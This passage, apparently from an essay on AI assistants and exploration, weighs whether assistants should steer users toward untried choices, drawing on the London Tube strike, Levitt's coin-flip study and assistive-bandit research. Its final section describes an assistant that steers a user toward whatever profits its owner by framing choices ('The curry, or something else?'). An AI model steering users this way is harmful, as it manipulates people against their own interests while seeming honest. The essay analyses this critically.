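The most serious objection to the middle position is that describing an experience good is no substitute for trying it. CoPref treats an experience feature as settled once the user has seen an example. That may be enough for sequins, but Nelson meant that buyers have to use the product to judge it. Nobody in the sweater study wore a sweater, so the study shows that examples help people state a preference, but not that they would have been happy with their choices. The office worker could look at photographs of the curry and read two hundred reviews and still not know whether she would like it.

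The people who would gain most from a trial may be the most likely to decline it. In the earlier example of the hot stove effect, 15 of the 25 people who gave up a good curry would go back to it permanently if they ate it once more. Suppose the assistant offers it honestly to all 25 and only five accept. About three will return to the curry, and the other twelve who would have returned after a trial will not. An honest description could even reduce the number who accept, since someone who avoids coconut will be put off as soon as the assistant mentions it.

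A supporter of stronger steering can therefore object that the middle position mainly helps people who are already curious. Red-Rec's participants saw a repetitive feed and were invited to change it, but half of those with a chat window still didn't open it straight away. People who are satisfied have even less reason to respond.

### Agreeing to find out

Defenders of the middle position can reply that a person can agree to a trial without being steered into it. The office worker can go on thinking that coconut is horrible and still agree to try the curry, perhaps because she is curious or because settling the matter would take only one lunch. The assistant only has to persuade her that it is worth finding out whether she likes it, and it can do that openly by telling her how many lunches she has ahead of her and why one bad plate is weak evidence. A default or a surprise substitution would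 get her to eat the curry without her accepting these reasons.

The assistant can also make the trial easier to accept by making it smaller. In the earlier example where a bad curry is worth −10 to her, she needs twelve later lunches to make up for the expected loss on a full plate. The assistant could instead offer to add a small pot of curry to her usual soup. If she can tell from a spoonful whether she likes it, and a spoonful is too little to make her ill, she might lose only the price of the pot, which we can count as 1. Two later lunches would make up for that, so she might reasonably accept the pot even if she had good reason to refuse the plate.

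Samples aren't always possible or informative. Someone who spends a week in another city learns a little about living there, but not what her third winter would be like. The middle position leaves more options untried in such cases, but pushing her would also be hardest to justify in them, because she can't easily go back.

Some people will refuse even the small pot. The assistant should then order the soup and drop the subject unless something changes, since constant nagging may be a form of manipulation. A few of those who refuse will miss a dish they would have loved, but many will be right to refuse. In the earlier example of curries and stews, a diner would enjoy a second plate of a dropped dish only 32% of the time, so an assistant that overrode every such refusal would serve about two disappointing lunches for each good one. That could still be worthwhile over a year of lunches. If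 so, the assistant can tell the diner and ask again whether she wants to try.

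## Do people in fact try too little?

Whether people try too little is hard to measure, because nobody sees how an untried option would have turned out. Researchers need something that makes people try an option for reasons unrelated to how much they expect to like it. A strike did this for commuters in London, and a coin-tossing website did it for people undecided about their jobs and relationships.

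### Commuters who had to find another route

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and all of them were open again on the 7th. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) examined whether commuters who had needed another way to work returned to their usual one after the strike. Those who did not return had presumably found a better way, and could have found it before the strike.

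They used four weeks of Oyster card records to identify 18,113 people who took the Underground every working morning. Passengers used these rechargeable cards for about 80% of journeys. Before the strike, one commuter in the group always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf. During the strike, this commuter started from Elverson Road instead, and afterwards alternated between the two routes for a while before settling on the new one.

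Some people would have changed their route that month without a strike, so the study needs a comparison group. The comparison matters most for the 6,946 commuters who had used the same two stations on all ten working days before the strike, because their travel could only become more varied. Larcom and colleagues calculated how much more likely affected commuters were than unaffected ones to be travelling differently a week after the strike.

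The size of the difference depends on who counts as affected by the strike. It is 5.4 percentage points if we count everyone who made a different journey during the strike, and 2.6 points if we count everyone whose usual first or last station closed. A third definition, based on how unusual someone's travel time was during the strike, gives a difference of between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

Larcom and colleagues think the true figure is close to 5.4. The cards record where people enter and leave but not where they change trains, so the second definition treats someone whose connecting station closed as unaffected, which hides part of the effect. That is a fair point, but the first definition also has a weakness. Some people who took a different route during the strike may have been readier to change anyway, whereas commuters have no say in which stations close. Among all 18,113 commuters, affected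 people were 5.7 points less likely to make their usual journey after the strike under the first definition, but only 0.9 points less likely under the second. The effect has the same direction under every definition, but its size is uncertain.

It is also unclear how long the change lasted. Larcom and colleagues counted people as switchers if they travelled differently on Friday 14 February, and got very similar results when they required a change on more than one day. Their records end on 15 February, so some switchers may have gone back to their old route later.

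Affected commuters cut their travel time by an average of only about 1% relative to the others, or 20 seconds on a journey of 32 minutes. Most of them had gone back to their old route and saved nothing, so the few who switched must have saved much more. If one in twenty switched and accounted for the whole saving, they saved an average of six to seven minutes each way. Travel time also leaves out factors such as crowding and the walk at the other end, which may be why some people preferred their new route.

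### Why they had missed the better route

The London Underground map shows the order of stations along each line but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many people take the train between them. If the map's distortions had kept commuters from finding better routes, those in the areas it distorts most should have learned the most from the strike.

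To test this, Larcom and colleagues measured how closely distances on the map matched real ones for each station's neighbours within two kilometres. Affected commuters were less likely to return to their usual station if the map matched poorly around it. This held in all four comparisons based on closed stations, but in only three of the eight that used the other definitions. Commuters on slow lines also seemed more likely to switch, although the evidence for that is weaker.

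Larcom and colleagues use Weitzman's rule for when an option is worth trying to test whether the effort of searching could justify the commuters' decision not to look. They take the average gain of 40 seconds a day and assume that it lasts for four years. To convert time into money, they use an earlier estimate that cutting 44 minutes from a daily commute is worth about 35% of a month's income. The total gain comes to about £380. A commuter would therefore be right not to try the best untried route only if avoiding the trouble of trying it for one day was worth more than £380 to her.

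The strike gave people two days of trials, and some may have gone on comparing routes afterwards, so finding a better route may have taken more than one trial. But even if it took ten, each would have to cost £38 to make the search a bad idea, which is a lot for an unfamiliar train journey.

The calculation also assumes that commuters knew how likely they were to find a better route. Larcom and colleagues suggest that people may have been too pessimistic. If so, a commuter could have weighed effort against benefit sensibly and still searched too little, because she thought there was almost nothing to find. In the journal version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) claim only that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour, and their abstract no longer includes the statement that people seem to experiment too little.

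An assistant could simply tell these commuters some of what they were missing, such as distances and train speeds, as the middle position recommends. However, many of them probably used online journey planners and still missed a better route. They could hardly have learned how crowded a line was at 8:15, or whether they would enjoy the walk from the station, without going that way.

In a University of Cambridge news item, Willems said that if we experiment as little as London commuters do, it may be to our long-term advantage when we can't get what we want or when others sometimes decide for us. The study supports the first half of this better than the second. The strike took away people's usual routes, but commuters chose the new ones themselves and could use what they knew about where they lived and worked. At lunch, the closest equivalent would be a kitchen that ran out of lentil soup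 for two days. The strike didn't test anything like an assistant replacing the soup with a curry of its own choosing.

### People who let a coin decide

Researchers can't force people out of their jobs to see whether they would be happier elsewhere, so Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, used coin tosses to study such decisions. In 2013 he opened a website where people struggling with a choice could toss a virtual coin. They asked whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), end a relationship (1,686), get a tattoo or grow a beard. Heads meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed people after two months and again after six.

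A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. After two months, people who got heads were 24.9 percentage points more likely to report a change than people who got tails. For decisions that independent raters classed as important, the difference was 11.1 points.

Levitt found that, six months after an important decision, people who had made a change were about one point happier than those who hadn't. The change may not have caused the difference, since the people who quit their jobs may have been the ones with good offers elsewhere. Comparing people who got heads with people who got tails avoids this problem, because chance alone determined who got which. But most people did what they would have done anyway, so that comparison would greatly understate the effect of a change.

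Levitt therefore used the coin as what economists call an instrumental variable. He divided the difference the coin made to happiness by the difference it made to behaviour:

$$\text{effect of changing} = \frac{E[H \mid \text{heads}] - E[H \mid \text{tails}]}{E[A \mid \text{heads}] - E[A \mid \text{tails}]}$$

Here H is happiness and A is 1 if the person made the change and 0 otherwise. For important decisions at six months, the published estimates imply that people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier and 11.2 percentage points more likely to have changed. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives an effect of about 2.15 points. (The scale seems to have run to ten. Levitt also calls it a seven-point scale, but the average answer was about 7.)

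The main results are as follows, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Important decisions | Minor decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of a change after heads, two months | 11.1 points (1.2) | 36.4 points (1.2) |
| Effect of changing on happiness, two months | 0.55 (0.50) | −0.07 (0.12) |
| Effect of changing on happiness, six months | 2.15 (0.65) | −0.08 (0.19) |
| Effect of changing on thinking the decision correct, from 0 to 1, two months | 0.46 (0.09) | 0.29 (0.02) |

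On important decisions, people whom a coin toss pushed toward change ended up happier on average than those it pushed against change. The two groups should have been equally happy if people who can't decide really have equally good options, so the difference suggests that they had been too reluctant to change.

### How far to trust the coin

The method works only if the coin affects happiness solely by affecting what people do. Suppose getting heads made people more hopeful, and this raised their happiness by 0.05 points whether or not they acted on it. Because Levitt divides by 0.112, that effect would add about 0.45 points to his estimate. Even without this problem, the estimate's standard error of 0.65 makes anything from about 0.9 to 3.4 points plausible.

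Many answers are also missing. The six-month estimate rests on 2,874 answers from 8,026 tosses on important questions. Some people dropped out, and part of the shortfall came from the project ending before 3,655 participants, across all the questions, were due to get their second survey. Missing answers would distort the result if, for example, people who got heads replied mainly when they were happy and people who got tails replied mainly when they were not. Levitt could check this because about 30% of participants had named a friend or relative whom he also surveyed. He found no sign of such a pattern for important decisions, although the six-month check compared groups of only 98 to 149 people.

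The friends' answers also helped address the worry that people who have left a partner or a job may persuade themselves it was for the best. In the simple comparison of people who changed with people who didn't, friends reported about as large a difference in happiness as the participants did. But there were far too few friends to repeat the coin-based estimate with their answers, so that result still depends on participants' own reports.

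The participants were also unusual. Most had heard of the project through media connected with *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular economics franchise, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All were struggling with a decision and had gone to a website to toss a coin over it. Strictly, the estimate applies only to those the coin swayed. It need not hold for a woman who, unlike them, is happy in her job and has no thought of leaving.

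When each question is analyzed separately, only quitting a job and ending a relationship show a statistically significant gain in happiness at six months. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.3, which is too imprecise to take literally. The estimate for going back to school is almost exactly zero and the one for having a child is slightly negative, but both are very imprecise.

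Quitting a job or breaking up differs from trying a curry, because someone who has spent years in a job knows a great deal about it. If she stays too long, she may be putting up with something she knows is bad. The hot stove effect predicts nearly the opposite, that people drop things too quickly after a bad experience. A supporter of steering can reply that some people may well stay in bad jobs because they underrate the jobs they haven't tried. Levitt's data can't distinguish between these two explanations, but an assistant would need to respond to them differently, because someone who knowingly puts up with a bad job may need courage or a deadline more than she needs to try another one.

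Choosing lunch is more like the minor decisions, where changing made no measurable difference to happiness. Yet people who made minor changes were much more likely to think they had decided correctly. Perhaps someone who starts a diet thinks it was the right thing to do without being any happier. This complicates Sunstein's proposal to judge a nudge by what people think of it afterwards, because the office worker could approve of having tried the curry and be no happier for it.

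Levitt calls his results "merely suggestive" in the article. He was bolder in the press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), which quotes him saying that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting". He also recommended choosing the change whenever you can't decide. That rule is reasonable for people who are stuck and want one. It doesn't follow that everyone should quit more, let alone that an assistant should press people who aren't struggling to decide.

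*Coin flip experiments as a measure of status quo bias* (2016), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about an earlier version of the paper, points out that some coin tosses turn out badly and that people value being in control. Levitt's participants were willing to give up some control, at least for one decision. He suggests that some of them may have wanted to avoid the regret that comes with choosing for themselves. Their reactions are therefore poor evidence of how other people would feel if an assistant took a decision away from them.

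### When people want too much variety

In other experiments, people abandoned their favourites too readily. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people switched to things they enjoyed less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *How Variety Alters Experience*, note that the listeners in these studies did not tire of their top-ranked songs, which counts against boredom as the explanation. Looking back, people nevertheless preferred the varied sequences, even though they had enjoyed them less at the time.

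An assistant that asked for feedback once a month could easily overestimate how much people enjoy variety. If it served the office worker a different dish every day, she might say at the end of the month that she had eaten wonderfully, even though she would have enjoyed most of those lunches more if they had been soup. To detect this, the assistant would have to ask her while she was eating as well as afterwards. If her answers conflicted, it would still have to decide which to go by, since people may reasonably care about having a varied life as well as about each meal.

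The timing of a choice also affects how much variety people choose. In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, Itamar Simonson compares buying several items at once with buying each one when it is needed. Brown and Feinberg describe one of his experiments, in which people who chose three candy bars in advance for three later occasions picked a wider variety than people who chose one on each occasion. Simonson and Winer (1992), in *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, found a similar pattern in records of yogurt purchases. The more containers shoppers bought on one trip, the more likely they were to choose flavours they didn't usually buy, but also to stick to their regular brands.

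An office worker who plans a week of lunches on Sunday evening will probably ask for more variety than she would if the assistant asked her each day at noon. Similarly, someone who asks in January for a surprise every Friday and then keeps cancelling it may be giving in to habit, or she may have overestimated how much variety she would want. An assistant shouldn't assume that her original request reflects what she really wants and that her cancellations don't.

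Repetition can become unpleasant. *Is variety the spice of life* describes another of Ratner and colleagues' experiments, in which people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song fifteen times in quick succession and were enjoying it much less by the sixth. But meals are spaced further apart, and a day between bowls of lentil soup may be long enough for someone to want it again. O'Brien (2019) argues that people may avoid repeating an experience because they wrongly assume it has nothing left to offer. This is probably truer of a film than of soup, but it means people can underrate familiar options as well as new ones.

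These studies don't directly contradict the London result. The listeners already knew which songs they liked best, so switching to a worse one taught them little about their tastes. People can seek variety without exploring. A diner might rotate among five dishes she knows, even though she likes one of them best, and never try the other thirty-five on the menu. An assistant might help her most by getting her to try one of those and then not steering her away from whichever dish she likes best.

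People can also explore too much. In the earlier example, an untried dish was worth 4.8 to the office worker on average and 9 at best. Once she has found a dish worth 9, trying a new one is worth 4.2 less to her on average than ordering it again, and she can't find anything better. An assistant that kept suggesting new dishes after that would make her lunches worse.

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the claim that people explore too little. Larcom and colleagues say their result is consistent with experiments that Anderson surveyed in 2012, in which people experimented less than standard theory recommends. But Rich and Gureckis's beekeeping game showed that people don't always neglect the value of information.

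### From the average to one person

The clearest evidence that people try too little concerns those who make the same choice almost every day, can judge the result quickly, can return to their old choice the next morning, and are misinformed about the alternatives. Daily lunch shares the first three features. The fourth depends on the office worker, who might have ruled out the curry because of one bad plate of something else, or might have an accurate idea of what the kitchen makes. The evidence for big decisions is weaker, and covers people who were already undecided and had asked for help.

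A supporter of steering can say that the average gain is still useful, because it is an assistant's best estimate for a commuter it knows nothing else about. The strike added about four and a half minutes to each affected journey, or eighteen minutes over two days of travelling both ways. Affected commuters then saved an average of 40 seconds a day, so as a group they made up the lost time in 27 working days. Larcom and colleagues conclude that the network became more efficient, in the sense that the winners could have compensated the losers and still come out ahead.

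However, nobody compensated the losers. By the same estimates, about 95% of affected commuters lost their eighteen minutes and found no better route. If an assistant sent twenty similar people on a detour, it could expect to help one of them. That person might save hours over a year, which may well justify *offering* the detour to all twenty. But it is a poor reason to impose the detour on anyone, because each of them would most likely be late for work and find no better route.

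The assistant can usually do better than the average by asking people what they have already tried. Suppose that ten of the twenty have already compared several routes and have nothing to gain. If the assistant suggests the detour only to the other ten, it still helps the same one person and wastes the time of nine people instead of nineteen. People know whether they have compared routes, which an assistant may not be able to tell from their travel records alone.

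Averages can hide more serious losses when the decision is a big one. Levitt's 2.15 points could mean that everyone who made an important change gained about that much, but it is equally consistent with seven in ten gaining 4 points and the other three losing a little over 2. His method estimates only the average, so we can't use it to tell which happened. The difference matters a great deal to someone thinking about leaving her husband, and she may have a better idea than the assistant of which group she would be in.

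## Can an assistant that is wrong about a person still help?

An assistant's model of the office worker covers what she likes, what she already knows and how she learns from a meal. Some of it will be wrong, even if she answers every question honestly. Rizzo and Whitman treated that sort of ignorance as a reason to leave people alone. Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit is a good test of that conclusion, because its assistant has very little information.

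The assistant can overrule any of a person's lunch requests, but only she finds out how good each lunch was. The assistant sees only what she requests next. Both aim to keep her regret low.

### Helping without knowing her tastes

The most encouraging result is Proposition 2, which proves that increasingly rare forced trials lead the pair to her best dish in the long run. The assistant needs no opinions about food. Suppose it picks the dish itself at lunches 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, working through the menu in turn, and otherwise orders whatever she has requested most often. With 250 working lunches a year, it would choose for her fifteen times in the first year and three times in the tenth. Because the trials never stop, one bad plate of a good curry can't permanently put her off it.

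As long as she asks for the dish with the best record so far more often than any other dish, she can be careless or moody the rest of the time.

But the long run may be very long. On this schedule, she would try the last dish on a forty-dish menu at lunch 1,600, more than six years in. The assistant could bunch the trials at the start, but then she would eat many more bad lunches in her first few months. An assistant with even a rough idea of her tastes could start with the promising dishes. So an ignorant assistant can still help, but slowly, and most of the practical value of steering depends on knowing something about her.

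### Copying a mistake

Proposition 4 shows that an assistant can make a learner's mistake permanent by ordering whatever she has asked for most, even though this sounds respectful. Suppose she enjoys the soup 60% of the time and would enjoy the curry 80% of the time, but her first curry is bad. If she always asks for the dish with the better record, she and the assistant will both stick to soup, and she will enjoy about 50 fewer lunches in every 250 than if she always had the curry.

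She would have made this mistake without an assistant, but the assistant does more damage if she would have corrected the mistake herself. Suppose she picks something at random one day in ten. On her own, she would eventually try the curry again. But an assistant that takes her most frequent request to be her real preference will treat an occasional request for curry as a slip and send soup, so she won't learn from trying the curry.

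Chan and colleagues conclude that the mistakes of someone still learning her tastes reinforce themselves, whereas the mistakes of someone who knows her tastes average out. The assistant they trained to help learners dealt with this by first trying the options on the person's behalf, then watching what she chose and settling on a favourite. It learned this plan without being programmed to follow it. The order matters because her choices are worth copying only once she has something to compare.

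### Pairing assistants with the wrong person

Chan and colleagues tested how much it matters if an assistant is wrong about how a person learns. Their simulated people chose among four options in each of fifty rounds. Each option had a fixed probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, of giving a good result (worth 1) rather than a bad one (worth 0). Always choosing the best option would give 40 good results on average, and choosing at random would give 25. The researchers trained a neural network to assist one type of person, then paired it with all the other types.

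The table shows how many extra good results each person got in fifty rounds compared with having no assistant.

| Type of person | How she chooses | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes she knows her tastes | Assistant assumes she is epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Best record so far nine times in ten, otherwise at random | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeats after a good result, switches at random after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
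| Thompson sampling | Picks each option as often as she thinks it likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper credible limit | Favours options that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index | Explores almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |
| Already knows her tastes | Best option nine times in ten, otherwise at random | +1.46 | +1.46 | +0.24 |

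An assistant that understands the epsilon-greedy person gets her about two more good results in fifty than she would get alone, but one that wrongly assumes she knows what she likes gets her about four fewer.

A person who uses the Gittins index, which is close to the best possible strategy, does worse with an assistant than without one, even when the assistant has the right model of her. The assistant could have avoided this harm by copying her requests, and Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to imperfect training. But real assistants are imperfectly trained too, and someone who already explores well has little to gain from one.

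The last column is somewhat reassuring for supporters of steering. The assistant built for epsilon-greedy learners helped all four of the imperfect learners and slightly helped the person who needed no teaching, while the one built for near-perfect learners harmed five of the six types. So it seems much safer to assume that someone is a clumsy learner than to assume she is an expert, at least among these six. Researchers use the upper credible limit strategy to describe how real people play bandit games. Five of the six assistants helped the person who followed that strategy, including the assistant that wrongly assumed she knew her tastes.

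Chan and colleagues stress that these are still simulations. Their simulated people never tire of a dish, and an option's value never depends on what they chose the day before.

### What her requests give away

The people who choose best by themselves aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who chooses lunch by win-stay-lose-shift does poorly alone, because she abandons an excellent curry after one bad plate and goes back to it only by chance. Yet with the right assistant, her regret is 3.5, nearly as low as the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone. She asks for the same dish again if she liked it and for something else if she didn't, so the assistant can learn her tastes from her requests and do the exploring properly.

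Chan and colleagues put a number on how much a person's requests must reveal. If there are N options, each equally likely to be her favourite, and the chance that the assistant picks a wrong one is at most f, then

$$I \geq (1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

where I is the information that her requests carry about which option is best, measured in bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) To be right nine times out of ten on a menu of forty dishes, the assistant needs at least 3.8 bits.

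The office worker may ask for soup out of habit, however yesterday's lunch turned out. Fifty requests would then give the assistant no more information than one. Better inference can't solve this, but asking her might. The assistant in the model can't ask whether she enjoyed her meal, but a real one can, and a yes or no after each lunch would give it as much information as win-stay-lose-shift does.

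Without such answers, watching someone choose can leave an assistant worse informed than before. In another test, Chan and colleagues had an assistant infer what each option was worth to a person from her first five choices. When the assistant wrongly assumed that she already knew her tastes, it considered the true values less likely after seeing her choices than before, for three of the five types of learner.

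### How far a small error can spread

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies the same problem without the bandit, looking at assistants that are wrong about which options a person could consider. In its example, a shopper has no way to judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits, so she buys the one with flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't realise this concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot believes she made the worst possible choice and infers the opposite of what she wants. If the office worker has only ever read the top of the menu, an assistant that thinks she has compared all forty dishes will conclude she has turned down the curry hundreds of times.

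It also matters whether the assistant expects the right kind of mistake. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares several kinds of irrational behaviour and finds that they differ far more in how much damage it does to ignore them than in how much they hinder an assistant. One of its simulated people sees only a few steps ahead, so she takes a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further off. An assistant that assumes she saw both infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

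An assistant's model of a person doesn't necessarily have to be nearly perfect for the assistant to help. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model can lead to an arbitrarily large error about what the person wants, but they had to construct biases specifically to produce this result. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error about the person's preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This is good news for anyone trying to improve assistants gradually, although a designer who can't measure how wrong the model is won't know how large the remaining error about preferences might be.

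An assistant can also make results worse when its model of the person is correct. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a cautious person who gives losses more weight than gains, with an assistant that knew exactly how strong this tendency was and corrected for it. When the riskier of two options had the higher average reward, she earned 82.0 over 300 rounds on her own and 84.1 with the assistant, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. An unbiased learner earned 100.4. When the safer option had the higher average reward, her caution helped her, and she earned 161.4 alone but only 159.2 with the assistant.

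In the second case, the assistant understood her perfectly but still made her worse off, because it treated caution as an error whether or not it helped her. Caution may not be an error at all. The simulated person wants only the highest total, but a real diner who hates bad lunches more than she loves good ones may simply prefer to be cautious.

### Advice to real people

The closest test with real people is in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, where 52 participants played a game with six slot machines for thirty rounds. In each round they first said which machine they wanted, then saw an agent's suggestion, then chose freely. The agent gave no reasons for its suggestions, and the steering was much weaker than in Chan and colleagues' basic game.

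We can't tell how useful an adviser will be from how well it would choose for itself. People playing alone had an average regret of 23. The best of the four agents, which explores at first and gradually stops as the last round approaches, had a regret of 22 alone and was the only one that improved people's results. A very similar agent that ignores the approaching end had a regret of 23 alone, only one point worse, but people paired with it did six points worse than people paired with the best agent.

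Participants immediately switched to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time, but the suggestions affected what they did later. On their own, people took an average of 5.4 rounds to get to the machines that the best agent would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they saw its suggestions. If the office worker says no to the curry on Monday and orders it on Thursday, Monday's suggestion may well have been the cause. An assistant that counts only immediate acceptances would treat that suggestion as a failure and might start to push harder.

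People also differed in which agent suited them. The researchers sorted participants by hand into 21 who explored first and then settled, and 31 who kept exploring at the same rate throughout. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the agent that also explores first and then settles. In the second group, only 16% did, and 39% did best with an agent that was much worse on its own but explored more like they did. The groups were small and sorted after the fact, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the simulations, where the assistant's assumptions about how someone learns mattered a lot.

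However, these agents could see every payout, and the payouts were the same for everyone, whatever their tastes. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) uses a set-up closer to choosing lunch, in which people read comics and their own ratings serve as the rewards.

An assistant might work out how someone learns from her behaviour instead of assuming a strategy. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, did this for people learning to control a robot arm. Beginners often forget that the arm has inertia, and they learn a little about it from each jerky movement. The method uses a person's early attempts to estimate how her beliefs change with what she sees, then plans the robot's movements so that her beliefs become accurate sooner. In a study with a real arm, it helped participants become better operators.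 But the robot has an accurate model of its own inertia, which is what it is trying to teach. A lunch assistant doesn't know how the curry will taste to her, and can teach her only by getting her to try it.

An assistant that knows less than the person may do best to follow her. In *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams*, Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues (2021) had a person and a robot build burgers together, each choosing some of the ingredients without seeing the other's next move. The robot often couldn't see whether the guest liked the result. In their method, the partner who more often sees the results leads, and the other predicts the leader's next move and chooses to fit. They prove that the team's regret then grows only with the logarithm of time, and participants preferred this robot to the alternatives. At lunch, the office worker can tell whether the food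 was good and the assistant can't. That suggests letting her lead once she has tried enough to judge, much as the trained assistant did in its second phase.

The assistant can also limit the damage from its own mistakes by advising less often. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) ran a large experiment with a system that gave advice only when it predicted that doing so would help. People made better decisions with it than with systems that advised them every time, and they responded to its advice more positively.

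All of these assistants used algorithms that researchers had designed or trained for the task, but many assistants today are general-purpose language models with their own tendencies. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) studies how such models play a two-armed bandit themselves. The experiment that matters most here would pair people with biased and randomised advisers and measure how much of the bias people pick up, but the paper leaves this for future work.

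### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

An assistant can predict very well what someone will do and still be wrong about what is good for her. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment that shows how this might happen.

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record friendly clips of under thirty seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. About 18% of this group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of everyone else.

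During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boosted clips, and total use was 2.18% higher. The boost changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical user's daily feed. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The effect on total use fell to about 1% after the campaign and disappeared after the sixth week.

Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. The recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any. Those users then had few chances to correct the estimate, and the little evidence they did provide was too weak to change the recommendations. The office worker who never goes back to the curry is stuck for the same reason. The boost showed these users celebrity videos, they watched, and the recommender updated its estimate. After the boost ended, it kept recommending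 celebrity videos to them.

The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. After the campaign, feeds shifted toward the kinds of video that fans of celebrity content already tended to get. The share of recommendations rose by almost 4% for games and fell by more than 2% for books. Live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't rank, were unaffected. The clips may instead have worked as advertisements and made people fonder of the platform generally. Luo and colleagues think the lack of effect on live streams counts against this explanation, though they can't rule it out.

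They say the campaign revealed high "latent demand" for the boosted content and that the new feeds matched users' preferences better. This is partly right, because people did watch more. But, as Brown argued of clicks and viewing time, the same behaviour can fit different wishes. Someone scrolling at three in the morning may be enjoying a free evening, or may have spent two hours meaning to go to bed. The system counts both as a better match. The people in the screen-time experiment Brown cites, who chose binding limits on their own use, would probably not agree that they had wanted another half-hour of clips all along.

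Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on users' welfare remains an open question, because they had no measure of how people felt. The platform had little reason to measure this, since its income from advertising and from commissions on sales and virtual gifts to live-streamers depends on people spending time in the app.

The experiment also shows that Proposition 2 relies on an unstated assumption, that the person's requests follow what she has enjoyed. Forced trials lead the pair to whatever she then requests most often. This is her best option in the bandit, where the assumption holds, but if her requests follow temptation instead, it is whatever tempts her most. Suppose a lunch assistant adds a free dessert to every order for a week, and afterwards she buys one every day. Judging by her orders, the trial was a success, but if she had told the assistant in January that she wanted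 to eat less sugar, it was a failure, and the assistant could have known that without new data.

### Assistants with aims of their own

In the assistive bandit, the assistant's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but the same methods would work for an assistant with other goals. Tian and colleagues' robot plans how to change a person's beliefs in whatever way earns it the most reward. This helps the person when the designers reward the robot for teaching her well, but an assistant's owner could instead reward it for selling curry.

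In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model a conversation between an assistant and a user who is choosing an item. The assistant knows how much each item is worth to its owner, but at the start neither the assistant nor the user knows how much each is worth to the user. The assistant divides the options into groups, as a waiter does by asking whether someone wants meat or fish. The user gets an impression of each group's average quality and picks the one that seems better, and the conversation continues until she has picked a single item.

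Suppose the soup is worth 9 to the office worker, the curry 6 and the stew 0, and the owner earns most from the curry. The assistant asks, "The curry, or something else?" The other two dishes average 4.5, so she takes the curry. The assistant hasn't lied to her, and in her own judgment she chose well, since the curry was better than the alternative seemed. But she never finds out that the alternative included a soup she would have liked much more.

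Banchio and colleagues prove that an assistant that fully knows her values could get her to accept any item that is at least as good for her as the menu's average. Here the average is 5, so it can get her to accept the curry but not the stew. She would turn down any lunch worth less than 5 to her, including the curry if it were worth only 4, but she could still miss the best one.

She is vulnerable only because she hasn't tried the soup. If she knew it was worth 9 to her, she would ask for it. So the people an assistant could help most by widening their experience are also the easiest for it to steer toward its owner's goals.

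In this model, an assistant that doesn't know the office worker's tastes is less dangerous. Its best approach is to recommend profitable items in a partly random order. In the worst case, this earns its owner only a little more than 1/(n − 1) of what a perfectly informed assistant would earn, where n is the number of items. With forty dishes, that is about a fortieth, though the owner would usually earn more. But everything that makes an assistant better at helping the office worker, such as knowing her tastes and how she learns, also makes it better at selling her the curry if its owner wants that.

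Banchio and colleagues, who did much of this work at Google Research, present the model as purely theoretical and point out that an owner's private aim could be a worthy one, such as showing people a wider range of sources. The method is the same whether or not the aim is worthy. A developer with no financial motive who wants people to eat less meat could have its assistant ask "The lentil curry, or something else?", and the office worker would still miss the dish she would have liked best.

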